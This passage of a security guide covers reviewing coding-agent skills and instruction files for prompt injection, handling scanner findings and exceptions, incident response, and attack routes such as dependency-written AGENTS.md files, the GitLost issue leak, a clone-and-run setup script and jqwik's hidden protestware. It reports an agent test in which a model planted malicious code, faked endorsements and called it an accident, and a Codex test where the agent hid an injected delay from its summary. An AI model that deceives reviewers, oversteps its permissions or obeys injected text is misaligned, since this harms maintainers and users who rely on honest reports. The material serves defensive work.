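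The other trick uses terminal control codes, which can erase text from the screen after a program prints it. Version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a Java testing library, printed an instruction to coding agents and then erased it this way. According to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), a person at a terminal saw nothing, but CI logs and agents that captured the output received the full instruction.

### Four questions about the text

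1. Whom does the text address? A setup guide may tell a person to create a key, while an instruction file tells an agent what to do. Text in a code comment that speaks to "the assistant" is suspicious because a compiler ignores it and a programmer doesn't need it.

2. What action does it ask for? The reviewer should write this down in one plain sentence with the data, the command and the destination. "Improve diagnostics" isn't an action, but "send the environment variables to this address" is.

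3. Does the component's stated purpose need that action? She should use the purpose that the team already agreed on. An attacker can change a skill's description in the same pull request so that it matches the new behaviour.

4. Does anything conceal the text or the action? An author can hide the text itself, for instance with invisible characters. An author can also write an instruction in plain sight that tells the agent not to mention what it did. Karliner's demonstration attack did both.

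Whether an instruction is hidden usually matters most, because an honest author has little reason to hide one from reviewers or users. However, the reviewer should first confirm that it is actually hidden. One scanner in the ramimac.me benchmark looks for invisible characters, but four of its top five results were ordinary emoji, and the fifth file contained no invisible characters.

If a pull request has several findings, the reviewer should answer the questions for each and then consider them together. Trail of Bits' *fp check*, a set of instructions for verifying suspected bugs, recommends the second step because findings that seem harmless alone may form an attack when combined.

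### Choose one of three outcomes

Reviewers should **reject and escalate** a component that asks for a harmful action its purpose doesn't need, especially if the request is hidden. Escalating means telling whoever handles security and starting the response described below. Reviewers should do the same if they can't settle the matter quickly. GitHub's *Responding to a security incident* advises teams to treat a signal as real if they can't soon rule it out, and to scale back their response later.

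Reviewers should **request a rewrite** if the component has a legitimate purpose but does more than it needs to or works unsafely. The new version has to go through the full scan and review again, because the changes could introduce something harmful.

**Accept with a recorded reason** if the action is necessary, visible and limited to what the purpose needs.

### Containing an injection and being exposed to one

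A component contains a prompt injection if its own text is meant to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is only exposed to injection if it causes the agent to read outside content, such as web pages or issue reports, where someone else could put one. Many useful skills are exposed.

Scanners use different codes for a prompt injection in a skill and for a skill's exposure to untrusted content, but a reviewer can confuse the two because both messages include the words "prompt injection". In Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, which explains the results of the scanner mcp-scan, the injection is E004, an "issue" to fix as soon as possible, and the exposure is W011, a "warning" to monitor. Snyk's *Agent Scan Skill Inspector* rates the injection critical and the exposure medium, and adds that exposure increases the risk "even if the skill itself can be considered benign".

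Snyk's published audits give W011 to three ordinary skills, in *ci*, *gh-code-scanning* and *skill-security* (all 2026):

| Skill | Outside content it reads | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `ci` | Logs of CI jobs | The agent takes test commands from the logs and runs them |
| `gh-code-scanning` | Code-scanning alerts | The skill groups the alerts and creates issues from them |
| `skill-security` | Skills that the user wants to check | The skill passes a report on them to the agent |

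None of these audits reports an attack in the skill. A reviewer who rejected every skill with a W011 finding would have to reject `skill-security`, a scanner that must read untrusted skills to check them.

The warning on `ci` deserves more attention because a stranger's pull request can often influence what a test job prints, and the skill's instructions require the agent to run commands it finds in that output. A reviewer should ask for a rewrite that takes the commands from a fixed list on the main branch. Snyk gives `ci` a second warning, W012, which covers instructions or code fetched from outside at run time. Both warnings arise because the agent reads the logs, so the reviewer has only one problem to solve.

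A reviewer can judge how serious an exposure is by checking for the three abilities that Invariant Labs says a data leak needs: reading untrusted content, reading private data, and sending information where an attacker can see it. A skill that summarises web pages reads untrusted content. If the agent also has access to credentials and can post public comments, the combination is dangerous even though each ability is normal. Removing any one of the three stops that kind of leak, but an injection can still delete files if the agent reads untrusted content and has a destructive tool.

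### Three findings worked through

The following findings are invented.

A colleague adds a section on prompt injection to a skill that helps agents review contributions. The scanner flags a quoted sentence in it that orders an assistant to ignore its rules. The quotation is addressed to an imaginary assistant, and in the text around it the colleague tells the real agent to report such sentences. Reporting them is the skill's purpose, and nothing is hidden.

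The reviewer still checks where the quotation ends, because an attacker could add a real instruction after it under the same heading. She also checks that the example contains no working address or command, since a model might mistake it for an instruction. Both checks pass, so she accepts the finding and records that the sentence is a labelled example with no working address.

A skill called `translate-docs` sends the manual to a translation service. It reads the variable `TRANSLATE_KEY` and sends the key to `api.translate.example`, the service that issued it. The scanner reports that the skill passes a credential to a network call. The skill has to send the key to use the service, and its description mentions both.

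However, `SKILL.md` tells the agent to print the key and copy it into a command. The model then receives the key, and the session transcript may keep a copy. Invariant Labs' warning W007 covers this. The reviewer requests a rewrite in which a short script reads the variable itself and can contact only that one address. The scanner will still flag the new version because the key reaches the network. She now accepts the finding and includes the address in the recorded reason.

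Suppose a stranger's pull request improves the layout of a skill that writes release notes, but also adds a line telling the agent to attach the contents of `.env` to a usage report, send the report to `metrics.example`, and leave this out of its summary. The `.env` file holds credentials, which release notes don't need, and the project doesn't use `metrics.example`. The last instruction also hides the action from the user. The reviewer rejects the pull request and escalates it. She doesn't ask for a rewrite, because a clean second version wouldn't explain the first and might distract the team from checking what the first had already done.

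### Check a model reviewer's explanation

A model reviewer can find the relevant line in a long file much faster than a person, but its explanation may be wrong. Trail of Bits' instructions have the reviewer start by restating each claim, which often exposes a false alarm at once. Suppose a model reports that the `translate-docs` skill "exfiltrates credentials". Restated, the claim is that the skill sends a translation key to the translation service, which isn't theft.

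A person can check an explanation in a few minutes:

- Find the quoted line in the raw file. A model may misquote a line or describe one that doesn't exist.
- Follow the data from where the component reads it to where it goes.
- Look for claims that the model took from the pull request, such as a code comment saying that the security team has approved the upload.

The last check matters most when the model says that a file is safe. OWASP warns teams not to trust a CI agent's comments until they have verified that the pull request didn't influence the agent. A second model isn't an independent check if it reads the same hostile text, and OWASP also advises treating output passed from one agent to another as untrusted. In the ambient-code reviews, the model was right, and a maintainer could have confirmed this by reading `CLAUDE.md`.

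### Who may dismiss a finding

A named reviewer who owns the component should decide how to handle a finding, rather than the author of the change. An honest author already believes the change is safe, which tends to affect how they read the finding. If an attacker controls the author's account, letting the author decide would let the attacker dismiss the finding. When an agent wrote the change, the developer who requested it counts as the author.

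Projects that send results to GitHub code scanning can enforce part of this. People with write access can be limited to requesting a dismissal, which an organisation owner or security manager approves or denies, according to GitHub's *Delegated alert dismissal*. A custom role can give others the same power. The reviewer sees the alert with the requester's reasoning and can comment on the decision, according to GitHub's *Reviewing alert dismissal requests*. The feature requires one of GitHub's security products.

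Under delegated alert dismissal, owners and security managers can still dismiss alerts directly, presumably including alerts on their own changes, so a team needs its own rule that they ask a colleague first. GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for code scanning* warns of friction and advises having enough security managers to handle requests regularly. If requests wait for a week, people will start asking for broader exceptions.

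If the project keeps its exceptions in the scanner's repository, the branch rules there can require approval from someone other than the person who proposed the exception. A colleague could still propose an exception for the component's author to approve, so the reviewer list for each exception should also exclude that author.

A sole maintainer can't separate these roles. She can usually rewrite the text in her own components until the scan passes, and ask someone outside the project to review the few findings that remain.

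### Tie exceptions to exact content and let them expire

The exception list described earlier names the rule as well as the hashes of the files. Prisma AIRS, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses only the files' fingerprint. According to the company's *Trust and Remove Trusted Skills*, a trusted version passes every later scan, whatever the scan finds. If a new rule detects an attack that the first reviewer missed, an exception based only on the fingerprint will hide it.

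The reason for an exception should be specific enough for a stranger to check. The scanner agent-shield requires a reason for each exception, and its documentation discourages vague ones such as "false positive". An exception can also have an expiry date. The scanner stores exceptions in `.agentshield.toml` by default, but a merge gate should point it to a copy outside the repository under review.

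An entry for the translation skill could look like this:

```yaml
- component: .claude/skills/translate-docs
  rule: credential-to-network
  files:
    SKILL.md: SHA256_HASH
    translate.py: SHA256_HASH
  reason: Sends TRANSLATE_KEY only to api.translate.example, which issued it
  requested_by: COMPONENT_AUTHOR
  accepted_by: NAMED_REVIEWER
  expires: 2027-05-31
```

An approval tied to a file's exact content still needs an expiry date, because the file can become unsafe without changing. For example, a translation service it refers to may close and somebody else may buy the domain, or the team may give its agents access to more credentials. A component that fetches instructions from a web page can also behave differently when that page changes.

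Six months is a reasonable starting point for how long to accept a finding that involves a credential or an outside address, and a labelled quotation can have a year. A scheduled job should warn the owner before the acceptance expires. After that, the finding should block the next change to the affected component but not unrelated pull requests.

### After a malicious finding

Rejecting the pull request keeps the file off the main branch, but a workflow or agent may already have loaded it. The team should check every workflow run that the pull request started, including runs on earlier versions, and find out whether a model reviewer ran in a checkout of the proposed files or a colleague opened the branch with an agent. If nothing loaded the file, they can save the evidence, search for related pull requests and report the account. If the file was loaded, or the team can't tell, they need to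 work out what the attacker could have reached.

Hamsen and colleagues list the three questions in Datadog's runbook for when an attacker has run code in a CI job. The last column shows the answers for the February attack on datadog-iac-scanner.

| Question | Where to look | Datadog's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which secrets could the workflow reach? | The workflow file, its environments and any credentials on the runner | No critical ones |
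| What privileges did its GitHub token have? | The workflow's `permissions` lines and the organisation's settings | It could write to contents and pull requests, but couldn't create, approve or merge a pull request |
| Could the attacker override source code or artifacts (built files such as release packages)? | Branch rules, tag rules and the audit log | Not on main or in tags, though the attacker did push a new branch |

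The second answer shows why a team has to read both the workflow file and the settings. The file alone suggested that the token could approve pull requests.

Reviewers can ask the same questions about an agent on a colleague's laptop. It could reach the keys in her files and her logged-in accounts, and could change anything she can. That is often more than an agent in a CI job could reach or change.

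The team can then work through these steps:

1. **Preserve evidence.** Save the proposed files, the full commit identifiers, the job logs and screenshots of the conversation before deleting anything. An attacker may rewrite the branch or lose the account. By the time Hamsen and colleagues wrote their report, hackerbot-claw's account had gone, although GitHub still returned a log of its activity. The saved instruction file needs a harmless name and a place where no agent will load it.

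2. **Stop what is running.** Cancel active workflow runs and end any agent session that has read the file. If the attacker is still active, this step and the next come first.

3. **Revoke every credential within reach.** Proof of theft isn't necessary, since GitHub advises replacing any credential that may have been exposed. Anyone who has the actual value of a GitHub personal access token can revoke it through GitHub's API, so a maintainer who finds somebody else's token in a log needn't wait for its owner. Replacements should wait until no job or agent can load the malicious file, or they may leak the same way.

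4. **Search the audit log.** On GitHub's enterprise plans, GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains how to find every event associated with a stolen token. The log stores a hash of each token, so the team should record the hash before it discards the token.

5. **Look for what the attacker left behind.** This includes unfamiliar workflow files, deploy keys, apps, self-hosted runners, and webhooks, which send data about the repository to an outside address. GitHub's *Investigation areas* also recommends searching for deleted rulesets and disabled secret protection, since an attacker may have weakened the gate for a second attempt.

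6. **Search for related pull requests.** Search every repository the organisation owns for the same account, address, file names and phrases, and include merged and closed pull requests. Across hackerbot-claw's campaign, Hamsen and colleagues counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories.

7. **Report the account to GitHub.** Maintainers of other affected projects should hear about it privately, with enough detail to search their own repositories.

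The fourth step has a short deadline because GitHub Enterprise Cloud keeps records of git operations such as cloning for only seven days, unless the organisation sends its log to another system. According to GitHub's *Investigation tools for security incidents*, audit logs don't record who viewed a page or browsed a repository, so even a complete log with no suspicious events doesn't prove that nobody read private code with a stolen login. A small project without an audit log still has its workflow logs and GitHub's activity view, which lists recent pushes.

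### If the file is already on the main branch

The team should first disable any workflow that starts an agent from main, then revert the change. A person should do this on GitHub's website or with plain git commands, because an agent asked to remove the instructions would load them first. The revert still needs a second reviewer, who should check that it removes everything the malicious pull request added.

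Reverting the file doesn't fix existing copies. Colleagues have to update their local copies and restart their agents, since an open session may still have the old instructions in its context. Branches that started from the affected version need the revert too. Karliner points out that poisoned rules often survive in forks, so a public project should announce which versions are affected.

Every agent session that has used the file since the merge counts as exposed, even if nobody noticed anything odd. Suppose a reviewer approved the release-notes line from the third example on a Monday and somebody found it on Thursday. The team would list everyone who updated their copy in between and every automated job that started an agent from main, then ask Datadog's three questions about each one. Since the line is in a skill, some sessions may never have loaded its full text. A developer whose transcript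 shows that her session didn't load it can reasonably keep her credentials, but without a transcript she should replace them.

Reverting the rule file doesn't remove the code that agents wrote while it was in place. In Karliner's demonstration, the outside script would have stayed in the web page. The team should also review the code that agents wrote between the merge and the revert for new addresses, new dependencies and weakened checks, and should hold any release that contains that code.

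### How much intent matters

A contributor's intent should affect how the team treats them, but it should have almost no effect on the decision about the file or the credentials. A stolen key works the same way whatever the thief intended, and the team usually can't establish intent in time.

A contributor's explanation of a finding is weak evidence. Hackerbot-claw described itself as a security research agent. At Datadog it left only a harmless commit, which fits that description, but at Trivy the attacker deleted years of releases. Researchers can agree on a test with the maintainers beforehand and use harmless content. Without such an agreement, the team should reject the change and follow the same steps, then discuss motives. James Fuller's lookalike letter helped the curl project, but merging the altered address would still have been wrong once somebody had noticed it.

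A harmful instruction is still unacceptable when its author explains it openly. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that jqwik's maintainer himself added a hidden message telling agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. He considers generative AI unethical, and his release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents. A user discovered the message two days after the release, when an automated update brought it into a project. His explanation does affect the response. Nothing suggests that he wanted credentials, so a team that had used the new version would look for deleted files instead of revoking its keys.

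An agent may have no clear intent. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project to solve its exercise. It opened a pull request and created a second account to endorse it. The Record reports that when a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history, called the malicious content an accident and arranged more fake endorsements. Willison quotes AISI as uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

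A human maintainer refused the code, which was the right decision however that uncertainty is resolved. The case also shows that reviewers should give little weight to friendly comments from unknown accounts or to an apology made after the discovery. The team should count an endorsement only if they know the person who gave it and have confirmed it outside the pull request.

If the change came from a trusted colleague's account, the team should contact her by phone or in person, because an attacker may be reading her messages. If she knows nothing about the change, her account needs the full response, including new credentials and a review of everything it has done recently. If her own agent made the edit, she and the team should look through the session for the web page or issue that contained the injection, because the agent may read it again and repeat the edit.

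## Attacks that do not pass through a merge

If an agent edits its own instruction file because of something it read on a web page, the merge gate can catch the edit. But an agent can do harm during a session without proposing any change. Branch rules and scans cover only changes to one repository's files, not what a dependency writes during a build, what a stranger posts in an issue, what a script downloads when it runs, or what a developer keeps on her own machine.

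### A dependency that writes an instruction file

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated attack on OpenAI's Codex. NVIDIA's red team wrote a malicious Go library, used it in a small program that prints a greeting, and asked Codex to change the greeting. During the build, the library wrote an `AGENTS.md` file into the project folder. Codex followed the instructions in the file, added a five-minute delay to the program and didn't mention the delay in its pull request summary.

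Git wasn't tracking the new `AGENTS.md`, so the file was not part of the pull request and a merge gate could not have scanned it. A careful reviewer could have found the delay in the diff, and might also have noticed that the greeting hadn't changed, since the file told Codex to ignore the user's request. Codex had no internet access during the test, which would have made credential theft harder but didn't prevent the sabotage.

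The attack requires a malicious package that already runs code in the build. NVIDIA reported it on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that it adds no significant risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, and it is when the build and the agent have the same permissions, because the package could then do the damage itself. But if the build has fewer permissions than the agent, steering the agent lets the package do more, such as open a pull request in the developer's name.

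NVIDIA's case was only a test, but jqwik is a published package, and its output contained a hidden message to agents. A package can also include an instruction file, and Claude Code would presumably load a `CLAUDE.md` from an installed package's folder as it does from any other subfolder. The pull request that adds such a package may show only a new name and version number.

Running builds in a container on a separate copy of the project stops a dependency from writing to the folder where the agent looks for instructions. NVIDIA also recommends pinning exact package versions, scanning packages before use, restricting write access to files such as `AGENTS.md`, and setting alerts for unexpected changes. Pinning prevents a surprise update but doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious. The team can search installed packages for bundled instruction files before an agent starts.

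### An issue that steers an agent with wide read access

GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team describe an automated job in plain Markdown and have an agent carry it out. In July 2026, Levi showed in *GitLost* how an issue opened by a stranger could make such an agent publish private files. Levi works at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

The workflow started when an issue was assigned. It read the issue's title and text, and it could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and post a comment. Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting and included a request for the contents of README files. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README from a public repository and a private one and posted both in a public comment.

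Noma demonstrated this attack on its own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). Attackers have also used issue text against real projects. For example, hackerbot-claw tried it at Datadog but failed.

"Misconfigured", the word in Expert Insights' headline, describes GitLost better than Levi's term, critical vulnerability. Levi stresses that the attacker needs no credentials or coding skill, but the attack works only if the agent can both read private repositories and post in public. By default, GitHub lets the agent read only the workflow's own repository and public ones. An organisation has to deliberately grant access to other private repositories through an additional token or app.

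GitHub had already expected prompt injection attempts when it designed the system. *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent runs in its own container behind a firewall, and that its calls to the model and to outside tools go through separate, trusted programs. These measures limit an agent that tries to exceed its permissions, but in GitLost the agent used only permissions that the workflow had given it. The model's own guardrails did not make up for the lack of narrower permissions.

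Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing and proposed a warning in the documentation. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub had not added one when the story appeared and didn't respond to The Register. GitHub's *Releases* page lists version 0.82.9, released on 13 July, a week after Levi's post. In that version, the default policy for the agent's command-line access blocks private repositories when the workflow runs in a public one. The timing suggests a response to GitLost, but the release notes list the change only as a bug fix. A workflow can opt out with the setting `private-to-public-flows: allow`, so a reviewer who sees that line should ask which private data the workflow needs to publish.

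Limiting the agent's read access to one repository stops this attack whatever the model decides. The most reliable way is to give the workflow no token that can read anything else. Since June 2026, teams have also been able to run these workflows with the job's built-in token, as GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced, so many can delete the stored token they once needed. A setting in the workflow file adds a second limit:

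```yaml
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: current
    min-integrity: approved
```

The `allowed-repos` line restricts the agent's GitHub tools to the repository where the workflow runs. Without it, they can reach every repository that the token can read. If an agent needs several private repositories, for example to find related bugs, it should post its answer somewhere private. According to IT Magazine's *GitLost*, Noma recommends limiting what an agent may post publicly, especially in response to issues.

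### Filtering outside content by its author

The `min-integrity` line turns on integrity filtering, which limits what an agent may read based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it. A separate program checks each item the agent requests from GitHub and removes anything below the chosen level before it reaches the model. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* presents this as an addition to filters for suspicious wording, which attackers can evade by rephrasing.

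| Minimum level | What the agent can read | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch | Reviewing and restructuring code |
| `approved` | The above, plus content from owners, members and collaborators | Updating documentation, and most other jobs |
| `unapproved` | The above, plus content from contributors, including first-time ones | Sorting issues |
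| `none` | Everything except content from blocked users | Detecting spam |

Public repositories have had `approved` as their automatic minimum since version 0.60.0, released on 17 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). Private repositories have no automatic filter.

Integrity filtering is least useful in the workflows that most need protection, such as sorting incoming issues, because the agent has to read what strangers write. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance lowers the level to `unapproved` for this reason. It is safer to keep the level at `approved` and name an approval label, such as `safe-for-agent`. The agent then sees a stranger's issue only after a maintainer has read it, judged it harmless and added the label. These reviews take up some of the time that the automation was meant to save.

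The filter checks who posted a text, not its content. If a maintainer copies a stranger's error report into a new issue, the report counts as approved. GitHub Next acknowledges that anything an attacker posts from a maintainer's stolen account does too. GitHub says the filter applies to what the agent fetches through GitHub's tools, so it presumably doesn't check text that a workflow puts directly into the prompt. GitHub Next adds that the filter can't prevent leaks from one repository to another. A team therefore also needs the limit on read access.

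### A clean repository that fetches harmful content

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) tested what can happen when a developer asks Claude Code to set up a stranger's project. They published the test as *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* through 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems.

1. The agent read the project's setup notes and installed the packages it needed.
2. The program stopped with an error message that named a setup command.
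3. The agent ran that command to correct the error.
4. The command started a script, which looked up a value on the internet and ran it as a command.
5. That command gave the attacker control of a shell with the developer's permissions, including access to the keys in her environment.

The harmful command was never in the repository, and whoever controls the online value can change it at any time without a commit. Hall and Engelbrecht report no real victims and no response from Anthropic.

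A scanner could have detected the attack, despite the claim that no scanner or human reviewer could. The script contained a visible line that executed whatever it had looked up, and a rule for download-and-run commands could flag such a line. A better explanation for why the attack went undetected is that nobody had to review the script. The attacker owned the repository and therefore controlled its branch rules. The developer ran the project without merging it into anything, so the files never went through her own merge gate.

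The attack works only if the agent can run setup commands, open outside connections and reach credentials. If the agent's machine can contact only the package registry and the model provider, the attacker's command can't connect back to the attacker. This limit should cover DNS lookups as well as web traffic, because the script obtained its value through a DNS lookup. Running the agent in a disposable container that holds only the cloned project leaves no credentials to steal.

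Asking the developer to confirm each command is less reliable here because the prompt would show only a routine setup command. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to display the contents of any script a command starts, along with anything the script fetches. Until agents do this, the developer has to read setup scripts before she lets an agent run them.

Hosted agents often come with limits on outbound network access. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that a firewall restricts the agent's internet access by default, though a team can change the firewall's rules or turn it off. A developer who runs an agent on her own laptop usually has to set up the container and network rules herself.

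### An unmerged branch on a developer's machine

A developer may check out a colleague's or stranger's branch to try it, then start her agent in a folder she has already trusted. The branch's unmerged instruction files and hooks then take effect. The `CLAUDE.md` that hackerbot-claw submitted to ambient-code was meant for a review workflow, but it could have reached a maintainer's own agent this way.

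Anthropic has confirmed that the earlier trust carries over to the new branch. A confirmation prompt before a project's settings take effect therefore helps only if it appears again. A developer can make sure it does by cloning the proposed version into a new folder, outside any folder she has trusted. She should read the settings, hooks and instruction files before she accepts the prompt, because accepting it activates them all.

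Often she only wants the agent's help in understanding a change, and then she doesn't need to check out the branch. With 123 standing for the pull request's number, she can run these commands while she is on an up-to-date copy of main:

```
git fetch origin pull/123/head
git diff main...FETCH_HEAD > pr-123.diff
```

The agent then loads its instructions from main and reads the proposal as a text file. Hooks in the proposal can't run, but its text could still contain an injection, so the agent shouldn't have access to credentials during this session. If a scanner or colleague has already flagged the pull request, the reviewer should read it without an agent, as described in the previous section.

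### A skill installed in a home directory

Claude Code also loads personal skills, which a developer keeps in `~/.claude/skills/` and can use in every project. She can install one from a public registry without opening a pull request, so the team's code owners never see it. A prompt about trusting a project's folder doesn't cover it either, because the skill isn't in the project.

This route has the clearest evidence of real attacks, because the malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' field study and the ClawHavoc campaign were on public registries, where anyone could install them. Removing a skill from a registry doesn't delete copies that people have already installed.

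The attack depends on a developer installing the skill and on her agent having access to something valuable. A team can reduce the risk of the first by keeping a shared repository of approved skills, protected by the same code-owner approval and scan as its other agent components, and having developers install pinned versions from there instead of from a registry. Personal skills then go through a merge check, but only if developers cooperate, since branch rules can't stop someone from copying a folder into her home directory.

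Isolation depends less on the developer's cooperation. If the team's standard container includes the project and the approved skills but not the developer's home directory, an agent inside it can't load her personal skills or read the keys stored beside them. She could still start an agent outside the container, so work that needs valuable credentials, such as publishing a release, should happen on a machine where only approved skills are installed.

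### Which control stops which route

| Route | What the attack needs | Control that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A dependency writes an instruction file | A malicious package that runs where the agent looks for instructions | Isolation: builds run on a separate copy of the project |
| A dependency includes an instruction file | An agent that works inside the package's folder | Isolation: the agent can't open package folders that nobody has checked |
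| A stranger's issue steers an agent into leaking private files | Read access to private repositories and permission to post publicly | Read access limited to one repository |
| A stranger's issue steers an agent within its own repository | An agent that reads text from unknown authors | Integrity filtering at `approved`, with a label for issues that a maintainer has read |
| A clean repository fetches a harmful command | Open outbound connections and credentials within reach | Limits on outbound connections, in a container without credentials |
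| A developer opens an unmerged branch | A folder that she has already trusted | Confirmation before the project's settings take effect, in a new folder |
| A developer installs a malicious personal skill | An agent that can read her home directory | Isolation: the container includes only approved skills |
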